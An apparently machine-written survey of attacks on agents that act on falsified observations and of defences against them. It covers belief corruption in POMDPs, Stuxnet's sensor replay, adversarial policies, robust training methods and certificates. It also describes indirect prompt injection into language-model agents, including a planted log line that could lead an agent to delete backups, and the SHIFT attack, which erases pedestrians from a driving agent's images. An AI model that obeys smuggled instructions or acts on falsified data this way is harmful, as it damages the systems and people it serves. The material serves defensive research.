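# Training agents to act on observations that may be falsified

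## Acting on observations that someone may have falsified

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, choosing each one based on what it has observed so far. Examples include the controller of a chemical plant, a program that defends a computer network, and a language model that books travel through web tools. None of them has direct access to the world. The plant controller relies on gauges, the network defender on telemetry (the logs, metrics, traces and alerts a computer system generates about itself), and the language model on tool returns (whatever a search engine or another program sends back). Anyone who can falsify these inputs can change what the agent does without touching the agent itself.

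Researchers knew by the mid-2010s that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Behzadan and Munir showed in 2017 that similar changes can also fool agents that learn by trial and error. Researchers have since developed many defences, but each works only against attackers with a particular limitation, such as being able to change a reading only slightly or to reach only one sensor. How well these defences work in practice therefore depends largely on whether real attackers have those limitations.

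### States, observations and beliefs

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions. The *state* is how things are, such as the true pressure in a tank. The *observation* is what the agent receives about the state, such as the number on the tank's gauge. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on if it follows its policy. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

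A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model of acting step by step when the state is hidden. *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (Zhang and Zhu, 2020) defines it by seven items: a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a turns state s into state s′, a reward function R, a set of possible observations Ω, the probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o when action a has led to state s′, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

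Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a *belief* b, a probability for each state that might be the true one. After taking action a and observing o it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum uses the old belief and the action to predict how likely each new state is. The factor O then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the observation, and η rescales the results so that they add up to one. The new belief holds all the information the agent needs from its history, so the agent can discard the old readings.

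O contains everything the agent knows about its sensor. If O describes the real channel between the world and the agent, the agent's belief is as good as the evidence allows. If someone has tampered with the channel, the agent still calculates its belief in the same way, but the result is wrong. A *corrupted observation* is an observation that is false, whether by accident or by design. An *attacker* is anyone who chooses the false observations to change what the agent does.

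### A correct update with a wrong model of the sensor

Zhang and Zhu's study shows the effect in the Tiger problem, a small textbook puzzle in which an agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. Each time the agent listens, it loses 1 point and hears a sound, which comes from the tiger's door 85% of the time and from the other door 15% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 20. The agent starts at even odds, and one sound from the left raises its belief that the tiger is on the left to 85%. A second sound from the left raises it to 97%. After just one sound, the agent already expects to gain 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5 points by opening the right-hand door.

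Zhang and Zhu placed a function they call a deceptive kernel between the sensor and the agent to change the observations the agent receives. One version added noise, so that the sound came from the tiger's door only 60% of the time. Another chose the door at random, and a third always gave the wrong door. The belief update in their analysis still uses the original 85%. With no kernel, the agent opened the safe door in 895 of 1,000 trials. That fell to 623 with added noise and 488 with the random sound. When the sound was always wrong, the agent never chose the safe door, and its average discounted return fell from 4.42 points to −19.50.

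A sound that always came from the wrong door did far more harm than one placed by a coin toss, because the agent's model of the sensor was furthest from the truth in that case. The coin toss destroys all the information in the sound, but the reversal preserves it, so a listener who knew about the reversal would open the safe door every time. Zhang and Zhu put a bound on the damage from a single observation. The probability that the agent gives to the true state after a true sound can be up to (0.85 / 0.15)², or about 32, times what it would give after a false one.

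Ordinary sensor errors tend to cancel out if they are independent and come at the rate the model expects, so an agent in doubt can listen again and get closer to the truth. But under the reversal, listening again makes the agent surer of the wrong door. Under the coin toss, the sounds keep contradicting each other and push the agent's belief back towards even odds. The agent therefore listened 5.20 times on average, compared with 1.33 when the sounds were not falsified. In 33 trials, it had opened neither door when the experimenters stopped it at 50 steps.

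More computation did not help either. In a second task, a simulated rover checks rocks from a distance and earns points by sampling the good ones. With unaltered readings, it sampled 1.34 rocks per run. With every reading reversed, it sampled none and took nearly the shortest path to the exit. Zhang and Zhu gave the rover's planner more simulations and a finer-grained belief, but its returns barely changed because it was still planning from false readings.

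The three kernels are fixed rules with no goal, so these results describe untargeted falsification. An attacker who wanted a particular door opened would need to falsify observations only when doing so would help get that door opened.

### A gauge that always reads "normal"

The obvious remedy is to include the possibility of tampering in the model. To see the effect, suppose a machine has a fault with prior probability 5%. A gauge reads "normal" or "fault" and is right 95% of the time, whether or not the machine has a fault. The machine's condition does not change during the readings, and the gauge's errors are independent.

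An agent that trusts the gauge and sees one "normal" reading puts the probability of a fault at

0.05 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0025 / 0.905 ≈ 0.28%.

Each further "normal" observation divides the odds of a fault by 19. After ten of them, the odds are about one in a hundred trillion, which is practically zero.

Now allow a 20% chance that someone has rigged the gauge for good, so that it reads "normal" whatever happens, and let the chance of rigging be the same whether or not there is a fault. If the machine is faulty, a run of n "normal" readings has probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05ⁿ. If the machine is sound, the run has probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ. Bayes' rule then gives

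P(fault | n "normal" readings) = 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05ⁿ) / [0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05ⁿ) + 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ)].

| "Normal" readings in a row | Fault, if the agent trusts the gauge | Fault, if the agent allows for rigging | Probability that the gauge is rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.28% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 10 | near zero | 1.5% | 31% |
| 100 | near zero | 4.9% | 98% |

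The agent's estimated probability of a fault falls to about 1.1% after two normal readings, then rises back toward its initial 5%. An honest gauge on a sound machine gives a false alarm about once in twenty readings, so it has only a 0.6% chance of giving a hundred normal readings in a row, whereas a rigged gauge always gives normal readings. A long run of them is therefore mostly evidence that the gauge is rigged. Once the agent is nearly certain of that, the readings no longer help it tell whether the machine is faulty, because a rigged gauge would read normal either way.

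*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out the general form of this, with a police line-up as one case. Suppose one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

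Gunn and colleagues also point out that the belief need not return to the prior. If the hidden failure is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, the limit shifts towards that hypothesis. This matters for deliberate attacks, because a saboteur has more reason to rig the gauge of a machine that is failing. If the chance of rigging is 60% when there is a fault and 20% when there is none, then as reassuring readings accumulate, the agent's estimated probability of a fault approaches 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19), or about 14%, which is nearly three times the prior of 5%.

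A cleverer attacker can avoid this by making the rigged gauge imitate an honest gauge on a sound machine, showing "fault" about one time in twenty. The agent then cannot tell the two apart from the readings. Over a long run, the probability of a fault settles at 0.01 / 0.96, or about 1.0%.

These differences affect how the agent acts. Suppose an inspection costs 1 unit, reveals whether there is a fault without relying on the gauge, and saves 50 units if there is one. Inspecting is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 2%, as it does before any reading. For the trusting agent, inspection stops being worthwhile after one "normal" and never becomes worthwhile again. For the agent that allows for a stuck gauge, it also stops being worthwhile, but becomes worthwhile again at the nineteenth "normal" in a row. The imitating gauge's readings never give that agent a reason to inspect,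 so modelling the possibility of an attack protects the agent only to the extent that the model resembles the attack.

Saboteurs have built such gauges. The Stuxnet malware attacked the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs from its code how an early variant hid the attack. The variant took over the controllers of the plant's valves and pressure sensors, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, and replayed them in a loop while it shut valves and let the gas pressure in the centrifuges rise. The plant's own control program kept running on the false inputs, and the control-room screens showed normal operation. (The better-known later variant, which altered the speed of the rotors, did not use the recording.) Because the loop contained real noise, it was closer to the imitating gauge than to the stuck one, but a suspicious observer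 could look for the exact repetition every 21 seconds.

Besides replaying one set of values, the attackers had to compromise the sensors at the feed and the two outlets. Langner explains that these sensors would otherwise have shown critical readings and set off an alarm when the outflow was blocked. How much damage the attack did is uncertain.

### How the threats differ

The gauge and tiger attacks both give a false input directly to an agent that has already been trained. Other attacks differ in when they happen, how they introduce the falsehood, how far it can be from the truth, and what the attacker knows.

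NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks on machine-learning systems by stage. During training, an attacker who controls some of the data can insert or alter records, which is called *poisoning*. After deployment, the attacker can change only the system's inputs. An agent trained on logs from a rigged gauge learns a wrong model of the sensor, whereas a false reading after deployment misleads an agent whose model is right about the normal case. In a backdoor attack, which needs both kinds of access, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the trained system to trigger an error.

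The attacker may alter the input on its way to the agent, or may act in the world so that correctly working sensors give misleading readings. Schott and colleagues draw a related distinction between altering an agent's observations and altering how its environment behaves. A false observation does harm only if it changes the agent's decision, because it leaves the true state unchanged, whereas a change to the environment affects events directly, however the agent interprets it.

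An attacker can often influence an agent's observations only by acting in the world. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot rewrite its pixels, and a trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market feed but cannot edit anyone else's. They tested this kind of attack with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers trained a new blocker against a fixed runner, using less than 3% of the training time the runner had received. The new blocker never learned to block, or even to stand. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

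To test whether the runner was losing because of what it saw, Gleave and colleagues fixed its view of the opponent at a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the same adversary 99% of the time, but blindness hurt it against a normal blocker, and it lost 78% of those games. Opponents that moved at random or went limp won less than 1% of the time, so strange behavior alone does not explain the adversary's success. The runner's sensors reported the blocker's true position throughout, so no test of their accuracy could have caught the attack.

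The *perturbation set* is the set of false observations that an attacker may show in place of a given true one. According to Schott and colleagues, research on observation attacks usually limits this set to a small ball around the true observation. For a true input x, the attacker may choose any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the bars measure the size of the change and ε is the limit. For a camera image, this can mean changing every pixel slightly.

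*Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) limits the attacker with a budget instead. The attacker chooses a rule that swaps one observation for another whenever it occurs, to maximise the chance that a robot ends up at a decoy goal. Each swap has a cost, and the total must stay within the budget. Unlike Zhang and Zhu's kernels, this falsification has a purpose. Its size is limited only by the budget, whereas Stuxnet's replay had no size limit at all.

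A defender has to assume some limit on how an attacker can falsify observations if those observations are to be of any use. Schott and colleagues note that as the set of possible disturbances grows very large, the policy with the best worst-case performance degenerates into choosing among all actions with equal probability, whatever the agent observes.

**What the attacker knows.** A *white-box* attacker knows the whole system, including its design and training data. A *black-box* attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls everything in between *gray-box*, such as an attacker who knows the design but not the learned parameters. Gleave and colleagues' attacker was black-box, because it could watch the runner's actions as often as it liked but had no access to the runner's inner workings. When judging a defence, it matters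 most whether the attacker is *adaptive*, meaning that it knows of the defence and chooses the corruption to counter it. The gauge that shows an occasional "fault" is an example, because it counters an agent that grows suspicious of unbroken runs.

### False data and smuggled instructions

Attackers can give language-model agents hidden commands or false information, a distinction that much of the security literature passes over quickly. These agents read instructions and data in the same stream of text, so an attacker can try to control one by hiding a command in a web page or an email, which is called *indirect prompt injection*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces it to the lack of a reliable boundary between the developer's instructions and third-party content, and notes that malicious content can also suppress or falsify information.

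An agent that looks after a server has to read its logs for facts. If someone smuggles an instruction into the logs, such as an order to delete the backups, a defence that stops the agent from taking orders from logs deals with it. That defence does nothing about false data, such as a log line reporting that the disk is full when it is half empty. The agent may believe the line and decide to delete the backups to free up space.

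Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, distinguish *instruction integrity*, which requires every action to trace back to an authenticated user, from *judgment integrity*, which requires the agent's reasoning to withstand hostile content that contains no command. For example, self-praise in a submitted paper can violate judgment integrity by leading an automated reviewer to rate it more favourably. CaMeL is a defence that fixes the agent's sequence of tool calls from the user's request before any untrusted text can affect it. They judge that it fully enforces instruction integrity but does not enforce judgment integrity. The biased reviewer makes no forbidden tool call, so CaMeL has nothing to block.

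Even judgment integrity does not cover false facts. Qu and colleagues define it by the equation J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where J is the agent's decision, q the user's request, d the data and δ whatever the attacker has added. The equation has to hold only for additions that are irrelevant to the task, meaning they would not change a correct reasoner's answer. Self-praise in a paper is irrelevant in that sense, but a false disk reading is relevant because even a correct reasoner who read it would change the answer. The agent in the server example could therefore satisfy the definition and still delete the backups.

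Their paper also shows how supposedly trusted parts of a system can fail. Most defences for language-model agents rely on the tools being trustworthy, but users of the agent framework OpenClaw install add-on "skills" written by strangers. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers planted over a thousand malicious skills on ClawHub, a site that offers them.

Researchers have tried five main ways to protect an agent against false observations. Each assumes that the attacker is limited in some way, and for each there is a known case in which an attacker did not have that limit.

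| Approach | What it assumes the attacker cannot do | A case where the attacker could |
|---|---|---|
| Make the policy ignore small changes in its input | Change a reading by much | Stuxnet replaced the readings outright (Langner) |
| Work out the true state from earlier observations | Keep a false story consistent over time | Stuxnet's loop of genuine readings matched the plant's recent past (Langner) |
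| Cross-check several sources | Corrupt most of them | Stuxnet also falsified the sensors that would have raised the alarm (Langner) |
| Train the agent on false data so that it learns distrust | Depart from the lies seen in training | A runner retrained against one adversary lost to a newly trained one (Gleave and colleagues) |
| Clean and label the data before the agent reads it | Write into the part of the channel that the agent trusts | Attackers planted malicious skills on ClawHub (Qu and colleagues) |

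## Making a policy ignore small changes in its input

An attacker may be able to steer an agent by shifting each reading only slightly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that had learned to play four Atari video games from pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered picture in that format would round the change away.

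The changes are effective because they all push the network's output the same way. Huang and colleagues calculated whether lightening or darkening each pixel would do more to turn the network away from its highest-ranked action, then moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. Their networks took in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the output were a plain weighted sum with weights of equal size w, changes of 0.001 that all pushed it the same way would move it by about 28w. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel, and would typically move it by about 0.17w. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found that calculated changes were orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on the game Pong. The attacker does not need the victim's network. When Huang and colleagues calculated changes on one network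 and used them against another trained with a different algorithm, the victim's score still fell significantly in most games.

If the attacker can make only small changes to an observation, the defender can try to train a policy that acts similarly on every observation close to the true one.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this aim in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds a perturbation set B(s) for each state s to an ordinary Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the attacker picks a false observation ν(s) from B(s), and the agent chooses its action from its policy π(a | ν(s)). The next state and the reward still depend on the action and the true state s. In their experiments, B(s) contains every observation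 in which each component is within ε of its true value. A POMDP fixes the probability of each observation in advance, whereas this attacker chooses observations knowing the agent's policy.

Suppose the agent's policy no longer changes. To the attacker, the agent is then one more part of the environment, and finding the best attack is an ordinary decision problem. The attacker's "actions" are the false observations in B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If it shows ŝ in state s, the next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a). Ordinary decision problems of this kind have an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness, so a best attack of that simple form always exists. The agent's value under it satisfies

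Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

and applying the right-hand side over and over to any starting guess converges to Ṽ.

The agent's own problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small example that we can picture as three rooms in a ring. In each room the agent either stays or moves on to the next. It earns one point each time it leaves room 1 or stays in room 2 or 3. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The attacker may report any room as any other.

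| Policy | Value from rooms 1, 2 and 3, true reports | Value from rooms 1, 2 and 3, best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leave room 1, stay in rooms 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 34, 33, 33 | 34, 33, 33 |
| Toss a coin in every room | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

A deterministic policy that depends on the report earns nothing, because the attacker can always report a room that triggers the wrong action. Tossing a coin does better, although randomness never gives an agent an advantage in an ordinary decision process. No memoryless policy is best from every room. To keep the full 100 in rooms 2 and 3, the agent must stay whatever the report, but if it starts in room 1, it then stays there forever and earns nothing.

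Since they could not count on an optimal policy, Zhang and colleagues limited the damage instead. They proved that the value lost to the best attack, in any state, is at most

α · max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · max |R|.

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. D is always 0 for the coin-tossing agent, so the agent loses nothing. The bound is very loose. In the three-room example, α is 19,802 but no policy can lose more than 100 points, so the bound is informative only if a false report changes the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. The bound's practical use is to show that training should make D small.

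Zhang and colleagues therefore added a smoothness penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

The sum runs over the states the agent visits, κ sets the weight of smoothness relative to reward, and D can be any convenient measure of distance. For a robot whose policy outputs a joint force plus some random variation, D is the squared difference between the average forces. A deep Q-network (DQN) scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score, so its penalty applies whenever some reading in B(s) would give another action the highest score or close to it.

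Finding the worst ŝ is the difficult part. One method searches for it by following the network's gradient with some added noise, but may miss it. The other, convex relaxation, computes upper and lower bounds layer by layer to bound the network's output over all of B(s) at once. These bounds are wider than necessary, but the output for every reading in B(s) falls within them.

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an ordinary agent's score fell from 21 to −21 when the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255, or one grey level. An agent trained with the penalty and convex relaxation scored 21 with or without the attack. In BankHeist, another Atari game, the ordinary agent's score fell from 1,308 to 56, and the penalised agent's from 1,235 to 1,232. A Pong agent trained on a mix of normal and attacked frames, a method researchers had used with image classifiers, scored 10 without an attack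 and −21 with one. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent attacked on half of its training steps scored only 174 points without an attack, compared with 3,168 for an agent with ordinary training.

### Training against a learned attacker

These scores depend on how good the attacks were. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the result about the best attack by training a second network to solve the attacker's decision problem. This attack is black-box and needs only to play against the victim many times. On Ant, a four-legged robot that normally scores 5,687 points for walking forward, the strongest earlier attack had reduced the score to 268. The learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

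The same paper separates two sources of weakness. The network may react sharply to a tiny change in its input, and the plan itself may leave no room for error. To isolate the plan, the paper uses a small grid with a target and some traps, and an agent whose policy is an exact table instead of a network. An attacker who could only misreport the agent's position as a neighbouring cell still sent it into a trap repeatedly. Once the attacker's rule is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary POMDP, and a standard solver found a controller with eight internal memory states that almost cancelled the attack. Memory can therefore help, and defences that estimate the true state from earlier observations build on this.

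This leads to a training method called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). It holds the attacker fixed while the agent trains on falsified observations, then holds the agent fixed while the attacker learns to make it do worse, and repeats. The best version keeps a smoothness penalty and gives the agent a recurrent network, which carries memory from one time step to the next.

| Training | Hopper, clean / attacked | HalfCheetah, clean / attacked | Ant, clean / attacked |
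|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Each attacked score is the lowest that hundreds of attackers achieved against one agent, and that agent is the median of 21 training runs, so these figures are less likely to be luck than most in this literature. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the penalty alone halved the clean score. On Ant, which has 111 readings an attacker can alter, ATLA without the penalty barely helped. Combining the two was the most robust method on every robot tested, but it still lost almost half of the clean score on Hopper when attacked.

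### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training an attacker alongside the agent roughly doubles the work. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces WocaR, a method that avoids this by estimating how much an attack could hurt the agent's performance from experience the agent has already collected.

They start from the fact that an attacker who controls only the observation cannot make the agent do just anything. It can only choose among the actions that the policy would take somewhere in the perturbation set. Call these actions A_adv(s). The worst-case value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s then satisfies

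Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′)].

The worst-case equation takes a minimum over A_adv where ordinary Q-learning takes a maximum over all actions. A second network learns this worst-case Q from stored experience, and training rewards the policy for choosing actions with high worst-case Q-values. Convex relaxation gives a set that contains A_adv and perhaps a few extra actions, so the estimate errs on the low side.

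Liang and colleagues use an example to show how considering worst-case value differs from applying a smoothness penalty. An agent can take two routes home that earn the same reward when nobody interferes, but one passes close to a bomb. The penalty can keep the agent's actions nearly constant on both routes, yet even a slight deviation near the bomb is fatal. That route has a lower worst-case value, so an agent trained to consider this value learns to take the other one. WocaR also uses a smoothness penalty, but weights each state by the gap between its best and worst action values. In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle and low when the agent's choice of action matters little.

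On BankHeist, an agent trained with the plain penalty scored 1,245 without an attack. With changes of up to 3/255 per pixel, a standard gradient attack lowered its score only to 1,176, but a learned attacker lowered it to 489. An agent trained with WocaR scored 1,220 without an attack, 1,214 under the gradient attack and 754 under the learned attacker. WocaR needed half as many training steps as the methods that train an attacker on three of four simulated robots, and three quarters as many on Ant.

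CAR-DQN is a later method for agents that score each action. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the state-of-the-art defences and attribute its robustness to its use of the Bellman infinity-error. A network's action values never satisfy the value equation exactly. Ordinary training reduces the average squared mismatch over the states it samples, whereas the infinity-error is the largest mismatch anywhere. Reducing the largest mismatch makes sense because an attacker can search for the reading at which the network's estimates are worst.

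### Minimising regret instead of maximising the worst case

An agent that always prepares for the worst can become too timid to do its job, while one trained only to keep its actions steady may have no plan for when an attack succeeds. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the second problem in a simulated highway task, with an attack used only at well-chosen moments. Against RADIAL, a defence that trains the network to keep its actions unchanged, the attack altered the chosen action in 5% of attempts, yet the agent's score fell from about 22 to 4. One of Belaire and colleagues' own agents, which drove so that a wrong action rarely led to a crash, changed its action in 60% of attempts and still scored 20.

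They define regret as V(z) − V′(z), the value of the policy at observation z without an attacker minus its value with one. Minimising the largest regret over all attackers is too hard to compute, so they use an approximation that adds up one-step losses:

δ(z) = R(z, π(z)) − min over s near z of R(s, π(z)) + γ · E[δ(z′)]

At each step, this measure takes the reward the chosen action would earn if the reading were true and subtracts the lowest reward it could earn if the true state were any neighbouring state. A driver who minimises the total over all steps leaves a wide gap to other cars, because a small error in the measured distance then has little effect on the reward.

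Regret in this sense measures only how much reward a policy loses when attacked, so a bad policy can have zero regret. The coin-tossing agent in the three rooms is an example, since it loses nothing to an attack but gets only half the possible reward. In one of their algorithms, Belaire and colleagues allow for this by training another network to choose, at each step, between the action with the highest ordinary value and the action with the lowest regret.

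In the highway task, a separate attacker was trained against each agent and could slightly shift the reported position of a nearby vehicle. WocaR's score fell from 21.5 to 6.2, while the regret-based policy-gradient agent's fell only from 21.0 to 20.6. On Hopper, with shifts of up to 0.15, the scores fell from 3,136 to 1,510 for WocaR and from 3,473 to 2,783 for the regret-based agent. The robot results should be treated with some caution, because the attack only maximised the change in the agent's action at each step, which can be weaker than a learned attack. In the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, an attack of that kind left an ordinary HalfCheetah agent with 1,836 points, while the learned attacker left it with −660. The regret-based method is also weaker where rewards are rare. In Pong most actions earn nothing straight away, so one-step losses carry little information, and the value-based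 version of the defence dropped to 14 under a trained attacker, compared with 18.7 for WocaR.

### Attacks that are too strong to learn from

Anyone using ATLA or a similar method has to choose how strong the training attack should be. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no single strength is right, because the same falsification can be harmless in one place and make the task practically impossible in another. In their example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, the attacker can remove nearly all the information in the observation and the agent can still recover, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing practically impossible. The attack is still useful for training if there is another route, because the agent learns to avoid the bridge, but if there is none, every attempt fails whatever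 the agent does, and it gets no feedback from which to improve.

They propose that a training attack should always leave part of the reward within reach. An attack is α-reward-preserving for a state s and action a if the best policy adapted to it can still achieve

Q_attacked(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)].

Suppose the best achievable value is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack allowed. With α = 0.3, the agent must still be able to achieve at least 44 under the training attack. α also determines how cautious the agent becomes. Apart from a correction term, the agent switches to a safer action when the gain in worst-case value exceeds α / (1 − α) times the loss in value without an attack. The gain must exceed 43% of the loss for α = 0.3 and the full loss for α = 0.5.

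In a small grid world where the attacker interfered with the agent's movements, standard worst-case planning produced an agent that would not approach the goal, while planning with α = 0.3 produced one that reached it. For larger problems, Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the return at each attack strength and use the prediction to set the strength at every step. With intermediate values of α, agents trained this way withstood a wider range of attack strengths than agents trained at one fixed strength or at random strengths, and they kept their performance when there was no attack. The argument may also help explain why the crude form of attacked training ruined the Hopper agent's performance in 2020, although Zhang and colleagues attributed that failure to unstable training.

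### What a certificate guarantees

A policy's score under attack shows only that the attacks tried did not work, whereas a certificate is a proof that holds for every attack within a stated limit.

The simplest guarantee covers a single action. If convex relaxation shows that the agent ranks the same action highest for every reading in B(s), no attack inside B(s) can change its choice at that step. For changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, Zhang and colleagues could certify all of their Pong agent's actions this way, 98% of their BankHeist agent's and 48% of their RoadRunner agent's. If every action in an episode is certified, the episode's score is certified too. An uncertified action may still be safe, as the RoadRunner agent's score did not drop under the attacks they tried. A second Pong agent, trained with gradient search instead of relaxation, also scored a perfect 21 under attack, but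 they could not certify any of its actions.

When some actions can change, the proof must account for the effects on the rest of the episode. The usual solution is to add random noise to every observation. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the attacker shifts a reading by at most ε. The noisy readings with and without the attack then follow overlapping bell curves whose total variation distance is at most 2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance is 0.04 for a shift of 0.1σ and 0.38 for a shift of σ. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the noisy agent averages 0.90 without an attack, its average under attack is at least 0.86 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. More noise strengthens the guarantee but makes the agent worse at its task.

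Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend such guarantees from the average return to a measure that also counts risk. For a total return X they certify a lower bound on

(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)] ≈ E[X] + (β/2) · Var[X].

When β is negative, variation counts against an agent, so one that always earns 10 ranks above one that earns 0 or 20 with equal chance, although both average 10. To get the bound, Li and colleagues replace the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to handle mathematically. This set contains every distribution of episodes within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one. Finding the worst case over it then requires optimising only two numbers. They estimate the remaining average from simulated episodes and subtract a margin so that the bound holds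 with 99% confidence.

In the experiments, agents had to land a simulated spacecraft, balance a pole or decide when to replace a machine. Risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, especially when the attacker had a large budget. Beyond a certain point, more risk aversion lowered the bounds because the agents became too cautious to earn much reward.

The guarantee applies only to the agent with noise added, and ε limits the total change over the whole episode rather than the change at each step. Under the usual Euclidean measure, a shift of 0.01 at each of 400 steps reaches a limit of 0.2. The derivation also assumes that the attacker acts only at the initial state. Li and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an early falsification affects everything that follows. They also cite a proof by Kumar and colleagues that, for average returns,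 an attacker's strategy can be converted into one that makes all of its allowed change at the start. They assume without proof that the same holds for the risk-sensitive measure.

### False images that change what the scene means

All of these defences and certificates depend on the perturbation set. Sun and colleagues argue that agents that use camera images have done well in tests largely because the perturbations in that set are so harmless. In a driving simulator, they changed every pixel by up to 15/255, which added visible noise but left the pedestrians on the crossing easy to see. An attacker who wants the car to keep driving would do better to remove the pedestrians from the image.

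Their attack, SHIFT, does this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The attacker first trains the model on unattacked episodes to produce a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, each step also adjusts the image to make the agent choose an action with low value in the true state, while keeping the image similar to real frames, as judged by a separate network trained only on real frames. The diffusion model works against any agent in the same environment without retraining.

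SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O bases each false frame on what has really happened and changes only the part that matters, such as the pedestrians. SHIFT-I bases each frame on the false frames it has already shown, building up an imaginary episode in which, for instance, the car is already past the crossing. When the attacker can falsify only a quarter of the frames, SHIFT chooses which ones using the state weight that Liang and colleagues designed for WocaR to measure where an agent most needs protection.

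The scores below were measured with the SHIFT-O attack applied to every frame. Without an attack, an ordinary agent scored 21.0 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway (a game about crossing a busy road) and 40.3 in the driving simulator.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −21.0 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Smoothness penalty | −21.0 | 19.4 | 5.4 |
| WocaR | −21.0 | 20.2 | 5.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | 10.2 | 0.9 |

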